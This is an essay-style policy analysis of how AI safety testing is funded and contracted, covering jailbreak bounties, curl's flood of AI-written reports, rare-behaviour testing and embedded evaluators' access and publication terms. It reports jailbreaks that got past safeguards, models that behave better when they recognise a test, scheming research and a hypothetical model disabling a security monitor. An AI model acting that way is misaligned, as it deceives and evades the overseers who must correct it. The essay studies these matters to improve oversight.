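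People can also disagree in good faith about how severe a fault is. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

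Anthropic then published a draft severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover.

Such a scale helps a company decide how urgently to respond, but it would be a poor basis for setting bounty payments. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for discoverability, so the tester who worked hardest could earn less. The score can also fall while a report waits for review if another company releases a model that gives attackers the same help. A bounty that used the scale could base the score on conditions the day the report arrives and pay extra for faults that were hard to find.

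### What higher rewards buy

Google's reviewers record no fault for most of the reports its bounty programmes receive. In 2024, Google roughly tripled the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems and left the maximum for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before | Found per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after |
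|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Reported with exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

The total number of flaws rose by about 37%, but the evidence that higher rewards caused this is weak. The evidence is stronger for flaws in the most sensitive systems, where rewards rose most. Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards saw no significant change.

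If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in high-severity flaws, each additional flaw cost Google about $17,000. That is more than twice the average reward, because Google also paid more for flaws that testers would have reported anyway.

The number of new testers each month hardly changed, but a small group of the newcomers was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two types of tester. Occasional testers report what they happen to notice, and a larger reward makes little difference to them, while professionals look for the work that pays best.

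A new bounty programme may draw testers away from existing ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) examined 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Existing programmes received fewer reports when a new one launched, and fewer still when the new one offered higher rewards. At Google, few testers moved between the company's own programmes, but the data couldn't show how many had come from other companies. A foundation that funds a generous bounty for one AI model should expect some testers to stop examining other models.

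### How AI changed the reports to curl

The curl project offered bounties from April 2019 to January 2026. It confirmed 87 vulnerabilities, for which testers received over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. An outside project, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money, so curl's maintainers saved no money by rejecting a report, though they did avoid the work of fixing and announcing a flaw. Their figures are still probably a fairer measure of report quality than those of a company that pays its own rewards.

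| Period | Reward offered? | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Three or four a week by September | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About one a day | 15–16% |
| One AI scan, November 2026 | No | 45 at once | 11% |

In 2025, people began sending curl large numbers of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg, the project's founder, also found that many reporters exaggerated what they had found and rarely helped fix it. He first tried milder remedies, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project then ended its bounty, explaining that rewards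 gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Reports fell sharply in February 2026, when curl also moved them from HackerOne to another site. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, and was soon receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, most of them now good. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all of them involved AI and that the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to its earlier level. At these rates, curl went from confirming at most one vulnerability every five weeks to about one a week.

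Stenberg doesn't credit the end of the bounty with this improvement. Posting as bagder, he wrote that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Rewards don't fully explain the earlier flood either, since Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, saw no similar rise. But the curl case does show that a well-known project can attract plenty of valid reports without paying for them. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), a release in October 2026 fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023.

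Overreporting also continued without rewards. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl reports of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Three were not bugs, and one described the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Most of the reports had therefore identified a real bug but exaggerated its importance. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the share they confirmed. Validity rates from different programmes are comparable only if the programmes use the same standard.

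### When finding faults becomes cheap

Now that AI can search for faults cheaply, most of the work in a bounty has moved from finding faults to judging and fixing them. In a weekly update, Stenberg (2026) reported that curl had received about ten new reports a day for several days in October. If each took two hours to assess, assessing them would occupy two and a half full-time reviewers, not counting the time needed for fixes.

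In response, the project has since 26 October asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, acknowledges that this will give attackers slightly more time to exploit these flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, says that outsiders can also challenge a severity rating, and that the maintainers will reassess it if the argument is convincing. An AI developer could not safely publish working jailbreaks, but it could publish how many reports it received, accepted and rejected.

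In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. The pause lasts until the end of the year, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*. The pause saves reviewers' time, but it also turns away people with real flaws to report.

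A company that expects this problem could spend less on rewards and more on reviewers. It could also run the cheap AI searches itself before opening the bounty, so it doesn't pay outsiders for faults anyone with the same tools can find.

### What AI developers have paid for

AI developers have mostly paid bounties for jailbreaks and for security flaws in AI products. Many of these bounties are for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole class of forbidden requests.

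| Programme | Fault rewarded | Highest reward | Terms or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Getting answers to forbidden questions at eight levels | $20,000 | 339 participants; four teams received $55,000 in total |
| Anthropic, later in 2025 | Verified universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Early access to updated safeguards |
| OpenAI, since March 2026 | Safety and abuse flaws in its products | $7,500 | Jailbreaks excluded |
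| OpenAI, spring 2026 | One prompt that gets answers to five forbidden biology questions | $25,000 | Vetted testers; confidentiality agreement |

Anthropic's first challenge lasted a week and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid less than 20 cents per exchange, not counting its own staff's time. The rewards averaged $162 per participant, but nearly everyone earned nothing. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a second bounty, which tested an updated version of the company's safeguards.

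OpenAI's public programme pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that testers can reproduce consistently, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To qualify, an attack that takes over a user's AI agent must work at least half the time. That rule makes reports easy to check, but it excludes an attack that works once in ten attempts, which a criminal could repeat until it worked. The report must also recommend a way to fix or reduce the problem. Google's top reward is more than 13 times as high, so the best professional testers may choose other programmes over OpenAI's.

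OpenAI runs separate, private bounties for some kinds of jailbreak. Its biology programme promised $25,000 to the first person to get the model to answer all five questions, but OpenAI could choose whether to pay anything for partial success. A tester who got answers to four of the five could receive nothing and be unable to tell anyone. OpenAI has a good reason to keep the methods secret, but it could let testers say how many questions the model answered.

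### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Developers sometimes cite an unclaimed bounty as evidence that a model's safeguards are strong. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, an outside bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Such a result is more reassuring the more likely the testers were to find a jailbreak if one existed.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness. (The figures here and below are illustrative.) If the reward goes unclaimed, that estimate falls to 9% if the bounty had a 90% chance of exposing such a weakness, but only to 41% if it had a 30% chance. A reader can judge which case is closer by asking how much effort the testers made, how skilled they were and how large the reward was.

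If the thousand hours are testers' working time, ten people working full-time could match that in two and a half weeks. The public can spend far longer on a model after its release.

The reward affects who takes part. Suppose a skilled tester values her time at $150 an hour, expects to need 400 hours and thinks she has a 20% chance of being the first to succeed. She would put in $60,000 worth of work for a 20% chance of winning $25,000. The reward would have to be at least $300,000 for this to pay off. Some people will take part anyway for interest or prestige, but a criminal who expects to make $1 million from an attack has a much stronger reason to keep trying.

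Skill is harder to measure, and the number of participants is a poor measure of it. A thousand beginners trying well-known tricks may be less likely to find an unusual weakness than three specialists. A developer could help readers by publishing how many testers had broken similar safeguards before and how close the best of them came to breaking these.

An unclaimed reward is also not evidence about faults that wouldn't have earned it. The Amazon researchers' method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, so Anthropic could still accurately say on 30 June that nobody had found a universal one, while warning that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

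A claimed bounty is much stronger evidence than an unclaimed one, because once a tester has demonstrated a jailbreak, readers know that the safeguard can fail, even if they know nothing about the other participants.

### Faults without a clear pass mark

Bias and dishonesty are poor subjects for a bounty because readers often need to know how frequently they occur in ordinary use. Suppose a tester searches through 10,000 conversations for the worst one and submits it as proof that a model falsely told a user it had checked its work. The submission shows only that the model can behave this way, and almost any model will sometimes make a false statement.

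A payer could set a threshold, such as a false statement in more than 2% of conversations, but testers would then look for the topics and wordings that push the rate above it. With bias, people also disagree about which differences in a model's answers are unfair. OpenAI will consider rewarding harmful flaws outside its listed categories if the tester can suggest specific steps to fix them, which testers could rarely do for a general tendency towards bias. A payer will learn more by hiring someone to measure how often a fault occurs in a sample of conversations chosen beforehand.

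### Discouraging bad reports without losing good ones

A modest charge for rejected reports can make doubtful ones unprofitable to submit, as the earlier calculation showed. A programme could collect the charge as a deposit and refund it for every valid report. Stenberg decided against charging reporters because international payments and refunds would create work and a fee would put off some people with real flaws to report. A $200 deposit also matters more to a student than to a security firm. If a programme does use deposits, it should give the forfeited money to a third party so that the developer can't profit by rejecting reports.

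A programme can use reputation scores without charging honest testers. It can review reports from people with good records first and limit how many a newcomer may have under review at once. The curl project similarly limits each contributor to two open proposals for changes to its code. But HackerOne's reputation system was not enough to protect curl from bad reports, and people can open new accounts to escape a poor record. A programme that relies heavily on past scores could also miss talented newcomers, who made an important contribution at Google.

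Admitting testers by invitation removes most bad reports and makes it safer to share dangerous material. It also lets the developer choose its testers, which brings back the main weakness of client-paid audits. The developer could leave out its harshest critics, and an unclaimed reward would be weaker evidence that the model is free of the fault, because fewer people had tried to find it. An outside body could choose the testers instead, using published criteria.

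A base fee with a bonus for confirmed faults suits long searches better. Suppose a payer gives 20 testers $6,000 each for 40 hours' work and offers another $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The payer would spend $120,000 even if nobody succeeded, more than twice what Anthropic paid out in its first challenge. But it would know that 20 people had each spent a week on the problem, and their notes would show which methods had failed.

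None of these remedies protects a tester when the developer rejects a valid report. That protection would require an outside referee who can see the confidential evidence and order payment.

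## Getting hard and slow questions examined

Bounties draw testers to faults they can find and prove quickly. A funder who also wants hard cases investigated has to pay for that work deliberately.

### What makes a question hard

Rare behaviours take many trials to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, an evaluator needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At ten cents a trial, that costs $300,000. (Prices and fees in this part are illustrative unless a source is named.) People query language models billions of times a day, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, so a widely used model could behave dangerously thousands of times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that testing can miss such failures even when the test questions closely resemble what users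 ask, because users ask so many more.

Some of these tests are starting to need fewer samples. The 2026 paper describes a way to use 500 samples to estimate the probability of a harmful answer that occurs about once in 10,000 responses. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. The researchers alter the model's internal workings to make a less safe version, sample its answers, and then correct for how much likelier that version was than the original to give them. An evaluator using this method needs access to the model's internals and still has to think of the right questions to ask.

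Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual during it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Apollo Research found a rate of 16% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo warned that the newer model might be just as aware but show it less. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards typically count only cases where a model states its suspicion.

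Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt asking models directly whether a conversation is a test can work well on one model and do little better than guessing on another. Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism* cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about tests changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most a small effect on models' answers. An evaluator could spend months on the question and still not know whether a model's good behaviour was genuine.

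Realistic tests can also be expensive. One evaluator wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He told Axios that he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). An AI company suggested letting its model find new flaws instead.

Other questions are hard because of when the behaviour happens. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator investigating conduct during training or internal use has to be present for months or search old records. Harms from long use take even longer to study. If an AI tutor makes pupils worse at working alone, the effect might take a school year to appear, and by then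 the developer may have released four newer models.

Claims that something is absent are the hardest to settle. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make, including that their models never tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. No number of clean records can fully prove that claim, though a single recorded attempt would refute it. Even 1,000 trials without a fault show only, with 95% confidence, that the fault occurs in less than about 0.3% of uses, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million.

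### Who avoids which questions

The earlier calculations showed that pay-per-finding and flat fees both steer evaluators away from hard cases. Under pay-per-finding, a hard fault needed a $1 million reward to pay as much per hour as an easy one. Under a flat fee, evaluators earn more per hour by finishing early.

Clients can leave hard questions out of an evaluation's scope, but they do pay for answers to some. OpenAI names biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) as areas for independent evaluation. Scheming is among the hardest questions to examine. The list omits harms from prolonged use, which are more likely to embarrass a company than to threaten its survival.

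Many governments and donors have priorities similar to the developers', so they may not fill that gap. The Illinois law and both federal proposals on outside audits concentrate on catastrophic risks. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic showed to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday harms too, though they have an interest in a broader scope because two of them organize a project that tests AI in ordinary use.

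Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a similar complaint about donors in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He writes that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organizations, belong to a network that grew on effective altruist money aimed at existential risks. He considers the prediction that AI will destroy humanity a crank claim. Readers who disagree may be glad that someone pays for this work, but his point that donors' interests affect which questions get studied still holds. Donors have paid for years of research on scheming that few clients would have bought, while an evaluator who wants to follow 500 pupils for a year may find no large donor interested.

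### Fines and unsolved crimes

American police face a similar choice between quick work that brings in money and slow work that may produce nothing. An officer can write a ticket in minutes, while a robbery investigation can take weeks and end without a suspect. Goldstein and colleagues examined whether police solve fewer crimes in cities that rely more on fines. They combined financial data from 5,935 cities in 2007 and 2012 with FBI figures on clearance rates, the share of crimes for which police charge or otherwise identify someone. On average, fines, fees and forfeitures made up 2% of the revenue that cities raised themselves, or about $10 per resident.

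The researchers first compared cities within the same county. For each extra percentage point of revenue that came from fines, the violent crime clearance rate was about 0.2 points lower, though this result is only weakly significant. There was no such pattern for property crime.

Their second method gave much larger estimates of 6.1 points for violent crime and 8.3 for property crime. It relied on police having more chances to ticket drivers in cities with long commutes. If commuting affects clearance rates only through fines, comparing cities with different commuting times shows the effect of fines. For a city that raises 10% of its revenue from fines instead of 2%, the county comparison implies a violent crime clearance rate about 1.5 points lower, while the commuting method implies one 49 points lower, which is hard to believe.

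The commuting method is fragile because commuting has little effect on fines. The published estimates imply that doubling the average commute raises the share of revenue from fines by about a quarter of a percentage point, and is associated with a violent crime clearance rate about 1.4 percentage points lower. Attributing that whole difference to fines produces the figure of 6.1. If long commutes also make crimes harder to solve for another reason, perhaps because fewer neighbours are at home to see anything, the 6.1 figure includes that effect too. Goldstein and colleagues did check that earlier crime and clearance rates were unrelated to commuting time, which rules out one alternative explanation.

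They conclude that small cities account for the whole effect on violent crime. Police forces in cities of up to 28,010 people averaged 20 officers, who often both wrote tickets and investigated crimes. Forces in larger cities averaged 248 officers and had more specialists. This pattern would support giving hard cases to a separate salaried team, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests. But in the county comparison, the estimate for larger cities was nearly the same size as the one for small cities and much less certain, so the study doesn't show that specialization solves the problem.

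The researchers had no data on how officers spent their time. Police may have neglected investigations, or residents who resented the fines may have stopped helping them. A reward for tickets could also make officers work harder overall, as it can in the *Policing for Profit* model. The study of clearance rates is therefore modest evidence that rewarding quick findings draws effort away from slow ones, and poor evidence of how much effort shifts.

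### Gaps in testing for social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured which questions about AI go unanswered. They scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources mostly by outsiders, on how well they covered seven topics. These were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant a source didn't cover the topic, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation.

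Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of the difference is probably because the researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations on these seven topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure how detailed a report was, not how good the testing was. Still, some of the gaps in coverage are large. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers, and outsiders hardly covered them either.

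The researchers also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become a touchy subject. Comparing the gaps suggests more money for evaluators would close only some of them.

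| Gap | Most likely cause | Would paying outside evaluators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report less on environmental costs than before late 2023 | Incentives, since they used to publish more | Only if developers share their figures |
| Hardly anyone reports on data workers' conditions | Lack of access, and few good methods | Only with access to developers' records |
| Developers report little on privacy | Few reliable methods | Yes, but slowly, by paying for better methods |
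| Outsiders seldom test less popular models | Evaluators' limited time and money | Yes |

Outsiders cover bias fairly well, and academics can study it with a public model and an ordinary research budget, which suggests that access matters as much as money. The study didn't record who funded each outside evaluation, so it can't compare evaluators by funder. It also left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the British AI Security Institute because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity, so its scores don't apply to tests for catastrophic dangers.

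### Paying for a plan, whatever it finds

One remedy, proposed by Kalkar and colleagues, is for a common fund to pay evaluators for following an agreed plan, whatever they find. The plan would name the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator would record the plan before testing and report any unplanned tests separately.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that specifies the hard questions in advance. Six people will spend four months investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. At $250,000 a year per person, a project of that size would cost $500,000.

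The main risk is that evaluators propose plans they can easily complete. Such a plan just looks cheaper unless the payer asks each bidder how rare a fault its plan would have a 95% chance of detecting. A plan with 300 trials would have that chance of detecting a fault that occurs once in 100 uses, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would require 30,000 trials.

### Accepting "could not be determined"

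An evaluator that gets paid only for clear answers will choose questions that have them. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore accept a well-supported finding that the evidence is insufficient, and have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists. Paying for inconclusive evaluations makes each clear answer more expensive. If evaluations cost $60,000 each and a third are inconclusive, the payer spends an average of $90,000 per clear answer.

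It also lets a lazy evaluator give up early. If the fee covers 300 hours of work that cost the evaluator $150 an hour, stopping after 50 hours saves it $37,500. The contract should therefore require an inconclusive report to list the tests the evaluator ran, what those tests could have detected and what further evidence would settle the question. Even an honest inconclusive report can do harm if the developer presents it as a pass. The payer and the developer can prevent that by agreeing beforehand on what will follow an inconclusive report, such as tighter limits on the model's use until someone answers the question.

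### Keeping a reserve for repeat tests

Repeat tests matter most when an evaluator sees something strange only once. Suppose a model disables a security monitor in one of 1,000 runs. The evaluator may dismiss this as a glitch, particularly if its budget is nearly gone. If the true rate is one in 1,000, another 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour again and, at $5 a run, would cost $15,000.

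The reserve that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for such repeats, incident responses, and reviews of disputed findings. Written conditions would determine when to release the money, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block its use. A $10 million fund that set aside 15% would have $1.5 million for this work, which could otherwise pay for 25 first-time evaluations at $60,000 each.

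The reserve's managers may be tempted to spend it on routine work, or to set conditions so strict that hardly any case meets them. Publishing the balance and the reason for each refusal would make both easier to spot. Repeating a test also doesn't correct a flaw in its design. A model that recognises the test the first time will probably recognise it again.

### Prizes for a named question

A prize can attract people to a question they would otherwise ignore. OpenAI and Apollo Research launched a $500,000 challenge on scheming, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. Only the sponsor's cost is known in advance. If 100 teams each put in $20,000 worth of work, they spend $2 million competing for $500,000, and many may not enter again. A prize for examples of scheming also rewards the most striking example and pays nothing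 to a team that searches carefully but finds none.

One solution is to reward entrants for accurate estimates instead of for finding faults. They could predict how often a model will do something dangerous, and the sponsor could then run a million trials to check, which would cost $100,000 at ten cents each. A prediction of zero could win if it was right. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a scoring method that the sponsor can adjust to penalise underestimates more than overestimates. This approach works only for behaviour that the sponsor can recognise automatically and that the model doesn't hide during tests.

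### Assigning the topics

A payer can also assign evaluators their topics. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least three: how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several organizations with different expertise to cover a range of priority risks. It also rules out any reward that depends on an evaluator's findings, so embedded evaluators who follow it couldn't compete for a prize for demonstrating scheming.

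Specialists cost less per developer if they study the same topic at several companies. A team that costs $3 million a year would cost six developers $500,000 each. Apollo Research makes a similar case for outside reviews of training, but says it depends on such reviews becoming normal practice across the industry.

Assigned topics can still leave out what the people assigning them overlook. Both lists above focus on the most capable models and their developers, and neither mentions pupils or data workers. A fund could set aside a fifth of its assignments for subjects that no evaluator has examined in the past two years, and choose them at random. Some of the money would go to unimportant questions, and the fund might have to pay an evaluator to learn the subject first.

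## Settling access, scope and publication in the contract

A developer can influence an evaluation without changing the fee, by limiting which models and records the evaluator sees, shortening the time available, or removing evidence from the report. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated terms on access, time and publication with several embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 and reached quite different agreements.

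### Access and scope

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. These conversations help because evaluators can request only the records they know about, and an employee may mention others.

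OpenAI agreed on narrower access with each of its four assessors. Apollo Research gets selected models, training data, monitoring records and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training.

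The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests using a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the whole programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

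A narrow scope can be sensible for a short project, since a small team could not study everything in six weeks. The rules for widening the scope matter more, because the team may find a reason to look further. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, so any refusal will at least be public. A contract should also set a deadline for answering these requests. In a project of 30 working days, waiting ten days for a reply uses up a third of the time.

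OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A contract that gives a developer this power should limit rejections to those grounds and let the evaluator publish how many people the developer rejected. Otherwise the developer could quietly keep out the harshest critics.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But the two organizations plan a larger assessment with deeper access in early 2027, after the pilot, and haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating the terms of the second assessment while writing its report on the pilot. Agreeing on those terms before that report is due would remove most of the resulting pressure on Transluce.

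### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals.

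Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a say over entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details instead.

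The sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but Anthropic's reply confirms that some evaluators need its approval to publish. A new evaluator probably makes more mistakes, but it also has the least bargaining power and the most to gain from pleasing the company. Instead of approving publication, the developer could have a fixed period to point out errors, after which the evaluator decides what to change.

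Developers' fear of losing trade secrets is reasonable, because someone who learns how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. But the same information may be relevant to safety, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a new training method makes a model more deceptive. The developer may regard the method as its most valuable secret, but readers can't judge the conclusion without knowing something about the method.

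The companies discussed two ways to prevent leaks. One was to have their employees observe the evaluators at work, which could discourage engineers from admitting mistakes. The other was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organizations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then depend more on the one it chose. A ban on individuals would protect secrets almost as well and only require METR to have separate teams.

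### What a developer may remove

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it could not veto publications by METR's embedded team. Sizov reports that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

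Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. It could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they concealed, so the right to explain a redaction is weakest for the most closely guarded information.

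| Agreement | What the developer may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, embedded team | Information in narrow, listed categories | Whether the redaction was justified |
| Anthropic and METR, November assessment | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
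| OpenAI and Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research rules out redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. The clause is useful, but OpenAI may still remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Almost all evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could usually find a permitted reason to redact an embarrassing detail. Apollo therefore highly values what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

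The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term in the table. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers and a released one did not, the public report could include only the reassuring result. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act. The committee oversees OpenAI independently of its managers, but it belongs to the same group of organizations, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's own governance.

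In financial auditing, a short opinion without the underlying evidence can be enough, because accountants largely agree on what the rules require. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI is much less mature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. When experts disagree about what a test means, a reader who sees only the evaluator's verdict can't tell whether other experts would agree with it.

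A payer can agree on the form of the public evidence before work starts. For example, a developer that refuses to publish exactly how much faster its researchers had become might agree to publish a range. If even a range would reveal too much, the report should mark the conclusion as one readers can't check. The evaluator can also assess the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, saw the unredacted version, and judged the company's redaction decisions on four criteria.

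### Statements by the developer's staff

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from talking with employees. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check because of a deadline. She may be wrong, or may be describing only one of several checks, so Apollo has good reason to ask OpenAI before publishing. But OpenAI has more reason to confirm remarks that make it look good. Apollo could look for a record of the check, although a check that nobody carried out may leave no record.

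A contract could give the developer ten working days to confirm an employee's statement or supply evidence against it, and let the evaluator publish the statement as disputed if the developer does neither. It should also protect the employee, because in a team of four a colleague may recognize her from the statement even if the report leaves out her name.

### Delays and silent exits

In its September principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days. That may be too long for AI, because the developer may well have released its next model by then. A contract can set a shorter limit and let the evaluator announce at once that it has found a serious fault, without explaining how to exploit it.

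A developer can also avoid a bad report by withdrawing from the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a joint assessment of how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR let each developer withdraw silently at any point before that developer approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth withdrew.

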